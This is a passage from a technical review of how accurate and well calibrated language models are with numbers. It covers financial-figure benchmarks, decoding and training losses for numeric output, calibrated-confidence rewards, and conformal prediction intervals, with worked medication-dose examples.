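In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid numbers in sentences from the annual reports of 453 companies and asked models to restore them from the surrounding text and tables. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and Llama 3.3 70B 37.0%. These scores may be slightly inflated, because the researchers kept only figures that three leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all labelled answerable.

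Many of Llama's errors were in scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these alone would have raised its accuracy to 57.7%. Stronger models made subtler mistakes. One hidden figure was the $20.2 million that a fund had paid for a 90% stake in a venture, which then bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million, almost three times too much. Their calculation left out the mortgage, which could be worked out from a table in the report.

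A summary can also mislead even when every number is correct. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sorts errors in financial summaries into ten types. These include wrong numbers, percentages or dates, but also attaching a fact to the wrong company, putting events in the wrong order and leaving out a qualification. Training a model on financial text doesn't necessarily help. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, both fine-tuned models invented figures substantially more often than the original model.

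### Confidence in financial calculations

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured confidence as agreement between repeated answers. Three small open models answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a benchmark of questions about changes, ratios and shares based on company filings. For each question, Wang compared a model's main answer with eight more samples and counted it as confident only if all eight matched it to within 2%.

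| Model | Accuracy | Share of answers that were unanimous | Wrong when unanimous | Wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 82% | about 23% | about 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1% | 72% | about 20% | about 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 36% | about 15% | about 53% |

Unanimous answers were wrong much less often than the rest, but 15 to 23% of them were still wrong.

Token probabilities and the models' own true-or-false judgements did little to identify the unanimous errors. The best of these signals had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.63. A probe of the models' hidden states did better, at 0.68 to 0.77. Reviewing the 20% of Qwen's answers that the probe rated most doubtful would catch 45% of Qwen's errors, compared with 20% for answers chosen at random.

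The grading accepted answers that were off by a factor of exactly 100 or 1,000, mainly so that 0.12 and 12% would count as the same. This hardly affects the results, because the grade depended on a unit such as thousands or millions for only about 1% of the FinQA answers. The choice of models is a more important limitation, since all three have 8 or 9 billion parameters and none used a built-in reasoning mode.

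Wang did not ask the models to state their confidence. The closest evidence on confidence is the earlier interval test by Bahaj and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini was badly overconfident on finance questions. The calibration of the leading models of 2026 on figures from financial documents is unknown.

### What an error of 10% costs

How much a 10% error in a distance matters depends on the distance and on what the figure is for. On a 500 km drive, the error is 50 km, which could leave a driver without fuel. On a 10,000 km flight, it is 1,000 km, but a passenger who only wants to know roughly how long the flight will take may not mind. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that percentage errors don't show such differences, since navigation may need accuracy to within metres locally but only to within kilometres across a continent.

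Small errors can matter when someone is buying furniture. If a gap between two walls is 2 m wide and a model estimates it at 2.2 m, they may buy a sofa that doesn't fit. That estimate would still score about 0.8 on VSI-Bench, and any estimate from 1 m to 4 m would count as correct on Q-Spatial Bench.

In company accounts, 10% is a large error. Auditors often start with the rule of thumb that a misstatement of 5% may matter to investors, although the US Securities and Exchange Commission warns against relying on a percentage alone. The median company in Panda's benchmark has revenue of $84.3 billion, so a 10% error is $8.4 billion. Subtraction can make the percentage error much larger. If a company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $95 million, its profit is $5 million. A model that reads the revenue as $110 million will calculate a profit of $15 million, three times the true figure.

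## Decoding and training methods that change the printed number

A program can print different numbers from the same probabilities, depending on how it scores possible answers. Further training can change the probabilities themselves. Researchers have tested most of these methods on ratings, mathematics or predictions from supplied data, and rarely on figures the model has to recall.

### Choosing between 50 and 500

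Suppose a model answers the same dosing question four times, with 50, 50, 50 and 500 mg. The mode (the most common answer) and the median are both 50 mg, and the mean is 162.5 mg. If the samples reflect the real chances, 50 mg has a 75% chance of being right and 500 mg has a 25% chance.

| Printed dose | Chance of being exactly right | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
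| 50 mg | 75% | 112.5 mg | 50,625 mg² |
| 162.5 mg | 0% | 168.75 mg | 37,969 mg² |
| 500 mg | 25% | 337.5 mg | 151,875 mg² |

The mean has the lowest squared error because squaring gives very heavy weight to a miss of 450 mg. But the model never produced 162.5 mg, and that dose is bad in either case. It is more than three times too much if 50 mg is right, and about a third of what the patient needs if 500 mg is right. Averaging the logarithms instead gives 89 mg, which has the same problem.

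Too much of a drug rarely does the same harm as too little. If each missing milligram does more than three times as much harm as each extra one, 500 mg has the lowest expected harm. If the ratio is below three, 50 mg does. The 162.5 mg dose is never better than both, whatever the ratio. Whichever dose the program prints, the reader doesn't learn that one sample in four was ten times the others, which is a good reason to check the dose before giving the drug.

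### Regression-aware decoding

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, apply this reasoning to decoding. Their method prints the value v with the lowest expected loss under the model's own probabilities:

printed value = argmin_v Σ_y P(y | question) × loss(y, v).

The number that minimizes expected squared error is the mean of the model's distribution over possible answers. The median minimizes expected absolute error, because raising the number slightly increases the error for answers below it and reduces the error equally for answers above it, and these effects balance when half the probability is on each side. If all wrong answers are penalized equally, the best choice is the mode, which greedy decoding is meant to find. Greedy decoding therefore suits tests that require an exact match, but not necessarily tests that reward being close.

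In the paper's example, a model reads a product review and assigns a probability of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five stars. Predicting the mode, five stars, gives an expected absolute error of 1.8 stars, while predicting the median, three stars, reduces it to 1.4.

The researchers drew 16 samples per question from three sizes of Google's PaLM-2. One task was to rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, and the other was to predict the star rating of an Amazon review. The table gives the root-mean-square error for similarity and the mean absolute error for stars.

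| PaLM-2 size | Similarity, greedy | Similarity, mean of samples | Stars, greedy | Stars, median of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 1.078 | 1.028 | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| S | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.301 | 0.285 |
| L | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.294 | 0.291 |

The errors fell by 1% to 5%, with the smallest drop in the largest model. Larger models sometimes concentrate their probability on fewer answers, which leaves less difference between the mode, median and mean. Errors on these scales can't exceed five points, so the results don't show how the method would handle an occasional tenfold error.

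In these results, Lukasik and colleagues gave more weight to the more probable samples, to imitate sampling at a temperature of 0.25. For samples drawn at a temperature of 1, this means weighting each by the cube of its probability. With probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the weighted mean of the four doses would be about 55 mg instead of 162.5 mg. The weighting reduces the influence of all rare answers, including correct ones.

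Choosing the best value under the model's probabilities also helps only if those probabilities are reasonable. *TRACT* (2025) notes that errors can remain high after ordinary training. It describes a follow-up by Lukasik's group, regression-aware fine-tuning, which trains the model to reduce the squared distance between the true value and the mean of its predicted values. *TRACT* combines this method with written reasoning, and *REAL* (2026) combines it with reinforcement learning. Both apply it to models that grade other models' answers.

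Such grades come from a short list of possible values. For its regression-aware fine-tuning baseline, for example, *RELISH* (2026) averaged over the whole numbers from 0 to 5 for one task and the multiples of 10 up to 100 for another. The list would be far longer for a dose or a population.

*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* describes how to find the median without listing or sampling the values, if all the numbers have the same number of digits. Take the earlier example in which 30 has a probability of 0.45, 28 has 0.15, and 25, 26, 27 and 29 have 0.10 each. Numbers beginning with "2" have a total probability of 0.55, so the median begins with "2". It is the number at which the running total reaches 0.50/0.55, or 91%, of that probability. The numbers up to 28 account for only 82%, so the median is 29. The same procedure gives the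 5% and 95% points, which bound a 90% interval.

### Intervals from token probabilities

Epstein and colleagues used a simpler way to build intervals for FermiEval's rough estimates. They asked GPT-4o-mini to answer with only the power of ten, as a whole number, and read the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They rescaled the probabilities of the whole numbers to add up to 1, then kept numbers, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passed the requested level. The interval runs from the smallest number kept to the largest.

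Suppose 5 has a probability of 0.50, 6 has 0.30, 4 has 0.08 and 12 has 0.07. The first three add up to 0.88, so a 90% interval needs the fourth. The interval then runs from 4 to 12, a width of 8, whereas without the 12 its width would be 2.

The table compares these intervals with the ones GPT-4o-mini wrote itself. A lower interval score is better.

| Level | Coverage, written | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, written | Score, token probabilities |
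|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.92 | 33.32 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.58 | 52.70 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.57 | 191.03 |

At the 90% level, coverage rose by 22 percentage points but the score got worse. Both are possible because coverage counts only how many intervals miss, while the score adds the average width to 20 times the average distance of the misses. Suppose that 22 misses in every 100 questions became hits, and that each had been a miss by one power of ten. This would improve the average score by 0.22 × 20 = 4.4 points. If the intervals also became 9.8 powers of ten wider on average, the score would worsen by 5.4 points overall, which matches the table. (The widths and distances are invented, because the paper doesn't report them.)

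At the higher levels, the wider intervals score better because the larger penalty for a miss justifies more extra width.

The paper may also have measured coverage and score on different sets of values. In one mode it describes, an answer counts as covered only if it is among the numbers kept, but the score always uses the full range. In the example, a true value of 8 would then count as a miss, even though the interval from 4 to 12 includes it and the score reflects the extra width.

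The method works here because one token can hold a whole answer such as 13, but a negative power may start with a token that is only a minus sign, and a dose such as 162.5 mg takes several tokens. Even the 99% intervals covered only 90% of the true values.

Epstein and colleagues also propose a method that needs no token probabilities. A program prompts the model for a 90% interval many times, then takes the 5% point of the lower ends and the 95% point of the upper ends. Under their perception-tunnel hypothesis, with β at 0.65, the lower ends are spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the model's full distribution. The 5% point of these lower ends is 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, the correct percentile, as it is for any other β. The method doesn't help if the model gives nearly the same wrong interval every time.

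### Losses that treat digits as quantities

Ordinary training uses a loss called cross-entropy, which, as explained earlier, gives no credit for putting probability on a nearby number. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, add a second penalty, the number token loss. If y is the correct digit and pⱼ is the probability of digit j, then

number token loss = Σⱼ pⱼ × |y − j|,

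total loss = cross-entropy + 0.3 × number token loss.

If the correct digit is 4, a model certain of 5 gets a number token loss of 1, and a model certain of 9 gets a loss of 5. The researchers also tried the squared distance between the correct digit and the average predicted digit, which is essentially the regression-aware fine-tuning loss. That version is flawed because it gives no penalty when the model puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8, which average to 4. The main version gives a penalty of 4.

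The inputs were mostly maths questions written in words. On the kinds of question it had trained on, a T5 model with 220 million parameters got 75% of the answers exactly right with the new loss and 64% without it. On harder kinds, the new loss raised accuracy from 37% to 43%. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters improved from 13.5% to 17.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When a small T5 predicted how funny people would find a joke, the new loss reduced its root-mean-square error from 2.01 to 1.81, about the same as with a separate numeric output. Adding the new loss made the loss calculation take about 1% longer. These models are small by current standards, and none of the tests involved recalling a real-world quantity.

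*HouseholdBench* (2026) applied the loss to predictions of household economic behaviour. Training with this loss did better than ordinary fine-tuning on numeric answers and probabilities, but these were also predictions rather than remembered facts.

The number token loss may make a model's probabilities less well calibrated. Suppose that, given the available information, a digit is 2 in 90% of cases and 8 in 10%. Cross-entropy alone is lowest when the model gives these digits probabilities of 90% and 10%. Adding the number token loss at a weight of 0.3 moves the minimum to about 96% and 4%. The number token loss alone is lowest when all the probability is on 2. Zausinger and colleagues observed more concentrated probabilities, which they present as an advantage, but they did not measure calibration.

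Cross-entropy is also more suitable for numbers than this line of work suggests. It is a strictly proper score, so with enough data and a flexible enough model it leads to the right distribution, even though it ignores the distance between numbers. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* found that on artificial data with exact labels, ordinary cross-entropy gave an average CRPS of 0.2165, slightly better than the 0.2197 from training on an estimate of CRPS.

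The same paper found a larger benefit when the training data included inexact measurements. A laboratory may report only that a value lies above the highest concentration tested. Replacing that report with a single figure trains the model to be more precise than the data justify. The paper's method instead maximizes the total probability the model assigns to all the values that fit the report. The model's task was to predict how strongly a new molecule would block a heart channel, an important test of drug safety. On 14,850 measurements, the method's average logarithmic penalty was 4.675, compared with 4.958 when a single figure replaced each inexact report and 5.083 when training left those reports out.

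### Scoring the whole number

The number token loss is computed separately for each digit and ignores the digit's place value. If the correct dose is 300 mg, a model certain of 400 gets the same penalty as one certain of 301, because each answer has one digit that is off by one. The loss also adds no penalty when the correct next token isn't a number. The correct token after "300" may be a space or a unit, and then only cross-entropy penalizes an extra zero that makes the dose 3,000 mg.

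Newer digit-level losses, such as those in *DEL* (2026) and *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026), also work token by token. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) adds a penalty for the error in the complete number.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, train models by reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on the finished number. The reward is minus the squared error, so if the target is 100, an answer of 101 gets a much higher reward than an answer of 200. The method did better than digit-level losses at predicting values from tables and measuring properties of computer code. But a model maximizes this reward by always answering with the mean, however uncertain the quantity is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training may narrow the distribution of answers.

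*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring a group of answers together. The method calculates the group's CRPS, then rewards each answer according to how much worse that score would be without it. Suppose the true value is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. The 8 would rank last if each answer were judged separately by squared error. Under this method it earns 0.36, the same as the 4, because it is the only answer above the true value. The 3 earns 0.11.

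Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the speed and memory use of programs from their code, and the properties of molecules from their formulas. Their training method gave a rank correlation of 0.66 between predicted and actual running times, compared with 0.61 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.60 for the squared-error reward. They also report better-calibrated uncertainty. Again, the model was given the code or formula and wasn't recalling a figure.

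### Quantile tokens

Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, train a model to predict a whole distribution in one pass. The input is a text, such as an Airbnb listing, along with eight similar listings and the spread of their prices. The researchers add a special token to the end of the input for each percentile from the 1st to the 99th, and the model converts its hidden state at each token into a price. Training minimizes the average distance between these 99 prices and the percentiles of the listing's actual prices over several months.

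For Qwen3-4B, the average percentage error was 26.9%, compared with 27.8% for a model that used the same set of similar listings but calculated every percentile from one shared hidden state. The 90% intervals were less than half as wide. In a second test, on predicting how long it takes for Stack Overflow questions to get an answer, the error fell from 98.6% to 84.3% and the intervals were half as wide.

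The main results give the width of the intervals but not their coverage, and the Airbnb intervals look far too narrow. Their average width, as the paper defines it, is about 5% of the listing's median price, while the predicted prices are off by 27% on average, so many of the intervals must miss the actual price. They seem to describe how much a listing's price varies from month to month and leave out the model's uncertainty about the price itself.

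The comparison of training losses supports this reading. Training with a version of the pinball loss produced 95% intervals with a width of about 150% of the median price, compared with 3.6% for the chosen loss. Zhu and colleagues call the wide intervals impractical, but the pinball loss had the better CRPS skill score, 0.53 against 0.47. For someone who wants to know what a listing will cost, the wide intervals may better reflect the uncertainty.

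### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can also train the confidence that a model states beside its answer. In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues have the model state its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. The input is a maths problem with a numerical answer. The reward for each response is

R = c + f + [1 − (p_before − s)²] + [1 − (p_after − c)²],

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, f is 1 for a properly formatted response, and s is the share of correct answers among all the model's attempts at that problem. If six attempts in ten succeed, the target for the first confidence is 60% in all ten. The target for the second is 100% in the six correct attempts and 0% in the other four. Both terms are versions of the Brier score, so honest confidence earns the most. The reward for correctness has to stay, because a model could otherwise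 do perfectly by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

The table shows the expected calibration error of the second confidence, compared with the same models trained only to be correct.

| Test | 7B model, correctness only | 7B model, CALIBER | 30B model, correctness only | 30B model, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
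| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

Accuracy on maths fell by only one or two points. The maths results look slightly better than they should, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which saved version of each model to report. The 30B model also got most of the improvement without the two-part design. An earlier method, which applies the Brier score only to a single confidence given after the answer, reached 0.029 on maths.

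SimpleQA, which includes many numbers and dates, is the closest test of recalled quantities in these experiments. The trained models also did worst on it. The 30B model was right about 5% of the time, while its calibration error suggests an average confidence of about 45%. Training on maths clearly reduced overconfidence about facts, but much remained, and the results don't separate numbers from names.

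CALIBER marks each answer as either right or wrong, so a developer would have to choose a tolerance band before using it for measurements or estimates.

### Access to token probabilities

Some of these methods work with any chatbot, while others need token probabilities or the model's weights. Epstein and colleagues could test their token method only on GPT-4o-mini, because the interfaces to the Claude and Grok models did not provide the 20 most probable tokens.

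| Method | Needed to get an answer | Needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or median of samples | Repeated answers | No training |
| Samples weighted by probability | Token probabilities | No training |
| FermiEval's token intervals | Top 20 first-token probabilities | No training |
| Exact median or quantile | Probabilities of all ten digits at each step | Usually weights |
| Number token loss | One ordinary answer | Weights |
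| CRPS reward | Repeated answers | Weights |
| Quantile tokens | The modified model's hidden states | Weights |
| CALIBER | One ordinary answer | Weights |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, estimate confidence when the answering model's token probabilities are unavailable. They run two other, open models over the text of an answer and count the tokens at which the two models' next-token predictions differ sharply. Confidence starts at 95% and falls by 9 points for each such token, to a minimum of 5%. For maths answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, the average calibration error was between 14% and 16% with this method, compared with between 32% and 40% for the model's stated confidence. The method requires the full written reasoning, and Li and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. A model may recall a dose without writing any reasoning, which would leave very few tokens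 to count.

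## Correcting intervals with held-out questions

If a model's intervals are too narrow, a developer can measure the shortfall on questions with known answers and widen later intervals to compensate. Conformal prediction does this and guarantees a chosen coverage on average, without needing the model's weights or token probabilities. The guarantee holds even if the model's uncertainty estimates are poor, but the corrected intervals may then be very wide.

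### Split conformal prediction step by step

Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals in FermiEval, their benchmark of rough estimates, with a method from Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model for an interval from L to U on each of n calibration questions with known answers y.
2. Score each interval by how far the true value lies outside it: s = max(L − y, y − U).
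3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. Widen every new interval by q at both ends, so that it runs from L − q to U + q.

FermiEval measures values in powers of ten. If an interval runs from 4 to 6 and the true value is 9, the score is 3. If the true value is 5, the score is −1, because the value lies inside the interval, one unit from the nearest end. When a model's intervals are too wide, q can be negative, and the correction narrows them.

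With 500 calibration questions and a 99% level, the rank is 0.99 × 501 = 495.99, which rounds up to 496. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 500, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501, so the chance that it is no larger than the 496th smallest calibration score is at least 496/501, just over 99%.

If the rank exceeds the number of calibration questions, no value has that rank. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, define the value as infinite in this case, so the interval includes every number.

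| Level | Rank used with 500 questions | Fewest questions for a finite interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 451st | 9 |
| 95% | 476th | 19 |
| 99% | 496th | 99 |
| 99.8% | 500th | 499 |

At 99.8%, the highest level in FermiEval, the correction equals the worst score among the 500 questions, so one extreme answer can determine the width of every later interval.

Romano and colleagues also prove that if no two scores are equal, average coverage exceeds the requested level by at most 1/(n + 1), which is 0.2 percentage points for 500 questions. FermiEval's scores are whole numbers, so many of them are equal and this limit doesn't apply. For example, if widening by 2 covers 88% of true values and widening by 3 covers 94%, requesting 90% coverage gives 94%.

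### Results on FermiEval

The correction brought all three main models close to the requested coverage. At the 99% level, coverage rose from an average of 65% to about 99%. The correction also lowered, and so improved, every interval score in the table.

| Model | 90%, original | 90%, corrected | 95%, original | 95%, corrected | 99%, original | 99%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.96 | 21.57 | 63.73 | 43.62 | 321.91 | 122.24 |
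| GPT-4o-mini | 27.92 | 20.78 | 55.58 | 42.68 | 237.57 | 108.98 |
| Grok | 28.93 | 23.32 | 59.25 | 42.57 | 318.56 | 125.31 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the corrected intervals also beat those built from token probabilities at every level.

At the 99% level, the paper's abstract gives a 54% decrease in the score, but its text gives an average decrease of 59.4%. The table supports the 59.4% figure, since the three models' mean score fell from 292.68 to 118.84. The 54% matches the decrease for GPT-4o-mini alone.

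### Valid intervals that are useless for a dose

Epstein and colleagues don't report how wide the corrected intervals were, but the scores suggest that they were very wide. At the 99% level, each miss adds 200 times its distance from the interval to the score. If 1% of GPT-4o-mini's corrected intervals missed, its average score of 108.98 is therefore the average width plus twice the average distance of those misses. Assuming that the scores are in powers of ten, like the answers, the intervals would have to span about 69 powers of ten on average even if the misses were an average of 20 powers of ten outside their intervals. A few extreme answers may have caused much of the widening.

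Even a far smaller correction would make an interval useless for a dose. Suppose a model gives a 20 kg child's dose of acetaminophen as between 10² and 10³ mg, and the correction extends each end by three powers of ten. The new interval runs from 0.1 mg to 1 kg, which includes the correct dose of 300 mg but also ineffective and lethal doses.

Calibrating only on dosing questions, with finer units than whole powers of ten, would probably give a smaller correction. But even a range from half to twice the correct dose, 150 to 600 mg, is too wide to act on. The correction adds no information about the drug. At best, a user who sees a very wide interval will know to find the dose elsewhere.

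### Temperature scaling

The intervals that Epstein and colleagues built from token probabilities can also be too narrow, because the model puts too much probability on its favourite answer. Temperature scaling flattens the distribution. If p(v) is the probability of the number v, the new probability is

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σᵤ p(u)^(1/T).

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Suppose a model gives three powers of ten probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. With T = 2, these become 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. A 90% interval then has to include the first two powers of ten instead of only the first.

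The researchers choose the temperature that gives the lowest interval score on the training questions, averaged across all confidence levels, and apply it to the test questions. Scores at 99% are several times as large as those at 90%, so the 99% intervals largely determine the choice. The paper doesn't report the chosen temperature or compare results with and without scaling.

Scaling never changes the order of the answers. It also can't add a number that is missing from the 20 most likely first tokens, the only ones the method uses. Unlike conformal prediction, it doesn't guarantee coverage on new questions. The researchers also describe tuning the sampling temperature and building intervals from many sampled answers, but they didn't test this because of the cost.

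### Extreme quantiles of repeated intervals

A developer without calibration questions could try the method of Epstein and colleagues, which asks the model for an interval many times, then takes a low quantile of the lower ends and a high quantile of the upper ends. They prove that the result approaches the correct interval of the model's full distribution as the number of responses grows.

The proof depends on their perception-tunnel hypothesis that each response reflects only a randomly placed slice of that distribution. Bahaj and colleagues' data gave some reason to doubt this hypothesis. If the full distribution is centred on the wrong value, the repeated intervals will be wrong too, and nobody will notice without known answers.

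The paper reports no test of this method, which could also require many responses. A 99% interval uses the 0.5th percentile of the lower ends, and with fewer than 200 responses that is roughly the lowest one.

### Average coverage and coverage for one drug

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all questions. A patient asking about one drug would want conditional coverage, which means that the probability holds for that particular question:

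marginal: Pr(y is in the interval) ≥ 1 − α,

conditional: Pr(y is in the interval | question) ≥ 1 − α for every question.

Intervals can reach their target coverage overall and still fail for a whole group of cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, imagine a group that makes up 90% of cases and whose intervals always contain the true value, while the intervals for the other 10% never do. Overall coverage is exactly 90%. In the same way, a drug that accounts for one dosing question in ten could get a wrong interval every time.

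No algorithm can remove this problem entirely. Barber and colleagues explain earlier proofs that when inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees conditional coverage without assumptions about the data must give intervals of infinite average length in almost all cases. They also considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage for every possible group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A method that meets this guarantee is essentially no better than one that gives 99.5% intervals in every case.

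A developer can still guarantee coverage for groups chosen in advance by calibrating each one separately. Calibrating 100 drugs this way at the 99% level would take at least 9,900 questions with verified answers. Even then, a drug's intervals could reach 99% coverage on average but fall short for questions about children.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration questions. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of coverage for any one set. By their formula, 95% of sets of 500 questions give coverage between about 98.0% and 99.7% at the 99% level. They suggest about 1,000 questions for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% at the 90% level.

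### New questions that differ from the old ones

The argument about ranks works only if the new question could just as well have been one of the calibration questions. People may ask a model because they can't find the answer, while a developer has to calibrate on questions with documented answers. The model has probably seen more of those documented questions in training, so the correction may be too small for the questions people ask. A new version of the model or a different prompt can also invalidate the old scores.

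Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated 16 open models on one of 17 MMLU subjects and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. The questions were multiple choice, so the method gave a set of options instead of an interval. Every model had pairs of subjects on which coverage fell well below the 90% target.

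Their remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. The weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish the two groups of questions. This raised median coverage for all 16 models and made the sets of options only modestly larger.

The method needs a batch of the new questions, but not their answers. It also assumes that the model makes similar errors on similar questions. This assumption may fail for doses, because two questions can be identical except for the name of the drug, and the model may be much more accurate about one drug than the other.

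### Widening in proportion to the stated width

FermiEval's correction widens every interval by the same amount. Suppose it adds three powers of ten on each side. If a model correctly places France's population at 10⁸, the corrected interval runs from 100,000 to 100 billion people. If the model is wrong by five powers of ten on a hard question, the corrected interval still misses the true value.

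Hobor and colleagues scaled the correction instead. If ŷ is the model's best estimate and w = U − L is the width of its stated interval, the score and the new interval are

s = |y − ŷ| / w,

ŷ − q × w to ŷ + q × w.

If a model states a narrow interval on a question it can answer accurately, the corrected interval therefore stays fairly narrow. The researchers applied this correction to their models' 95% intervals, which originally covered only 9% to 44% of true values, and calibrated separately for each model, level of reasoning effort and dataset. Coverage came close to 95% for most of these combinations.

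The correction again widened the intervals. The value of q was typically between 2 and 5, which the paper describes as expanding the intervals two to five times. By the paper's formula, however, the new interval extends q times the original width on each side of the estimate, so it is 4 to 10 times as wide as the original. For an estimate of 18%, an interval of 15% to 21% would become 6% to 30% at q = 2. At q = 5, it would run from below zero to 48%.

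The calibration sets were also small, with at most 30 questions each. With 30 questions, the method uses the largest score. Coverage would then average about 97%, but one set in 20 would give coverage below 90.5%. The paper recommends at least 15 calibration questions per group, but a finite 95% interval with the full guarantee requires at least 19.

Scaling helps only if the stated width is related to the likely error. It was for the models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested, but in Renda and colleagues' tests the relationship was reliable only for health. Scaling also has no effect when a model gives the same number for both ends, because a width of zero stays zero when multiplied.

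Outside language models, the benefit of adapting the width varies. In a simulation by Romano and colleagues, fixed intervals had a length of 2.91, scaled ones averaged 2.86, and intervals built from trained quantile estimates averaged 1.99, all with coverage of about 91%. FermiEval uses the same conformal score as the quantile method, but its intervals come from a prompt, so they may not narrow as much. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of time-series forecasting, found a larger benefit from scaling. With a target of 90%, fixed widening covered 83.3% of true values with an average width of 21.85%, while scaled widening covered 95.8% with an average width of 17.68%. The study had only 24 test cases, so the difference in coverage amounts to three cases.

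Adapting the width of intervals doesn't guarantee equal coverage across groups. When *Geometry-Aware Uncertainty Quantification via Conformal Prediction on Manifolds* (2026) adapted the width for predicted positions on a sphere, coverage in the worst group rose only from 81.4% to 83.9%, still below the 90% target.

### Intervals for ratings

Much of the recent conformal work on numbers from language models concerns ratings. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had three vision-language models rate answers to visual questions on a scale of 1 to 5. They used the token probabilities of the five ratings to build 90% intervals for the score a person had given. The table shows four methods for one model, LLaVA-Critic-7B. An interval can be at most 4 points wide.

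| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed widening | 89.5% | 3.23 |
| R2CCP, which learns a full distribution of scores | 90.0% | 3.05 |
| CHR, which favours narrow intervals | 88.0% | 2.97 |
| Romano and colleagues' method | 99.6% | 3.95 |

After rounding to whole ratings, the last method returned 1 to 5 for every answer, an uninformative interval that always contains the human score because it covers the whole scale. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the weak relationship between the token probabilities and the human scores. R2CCP adjusts the width of each interval, but its intervals were only about 6% narrower than the fixed-width ones.

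The average width of the adaptive intervals varied by task, from 2.08 for judging the aesthetics of images to 3.50 for questions about infographics. On a cleaner set of image captions, with scores from several people, intervals were 4.5 times narrower for the same model and method. Gemini 2.5 Flash was badly overconfident, giving one rating a probability above 99% in 83% of cases. But its probabilities still helped to predict the human score, and it had the narrowest intervals of the three models.

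*Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) found a similar trade-off for models that rate text. The methods that consistently reached 90% coverage gave the widest intervals, while those with narrower intervals often covered less than 85%. Combining several models as judges gave more stable results.

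## Lookup, calculators and code

The corrections described so far leave the model to produce the figure itself. A developer can instead have the model look up the rule and hand the arithmetic to a program. This removes most errors of memory and calculation, but the program will still give a precise but wrong answer if the input or the rule is wrong.

### One dose, step by step

A careful system for doses has five steps:

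1. Find the rule in a trusted source, such as the drug's label.
2. Extract each input together with its unit.
3. Do the calculation in code.
4. Check the inputs and the result against hard limits.
5. If an input is missing, ask for it or decline to answer.

As an illustration, take a child who weighs 18 kg, a rule of 15 mg of acetaminophen per kilogram, and a liquid with 160 mg in every 5 mL:

dose = 18 kg × 15 mg/kg = 270 mg,

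volume = 270 mg × 5 mL / 160 mg = 8.4 mL.

Code can do the arithmetic correctly and still return the wrong dose if the model enters the wrong inputs. Suppose the parent gives the weight as 39.7 lb and the model records it as 39.7 kg. The code returns 595.5 mg, or 18.6 mL, which is 2.2 times the right dose. If the model instead misreads the strength as 160 mg per millilitre, the code returns 1.7 mL, a fifth of the right dose.

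Several obvious dose limits would not catch a weight in pounds recorded as kilograms. The dose of 595.5 mg is below the adult single dose of 1,000 mg. It is also exactly 15 mg per kilogram of the recorded weight, so a per-kilogram limit would allow it. A daily limit of 75 mg per kilogram would also fail, because the program would use the same wrong weight and calculate the limit as 2,978 mg instead of 1,350 mg.

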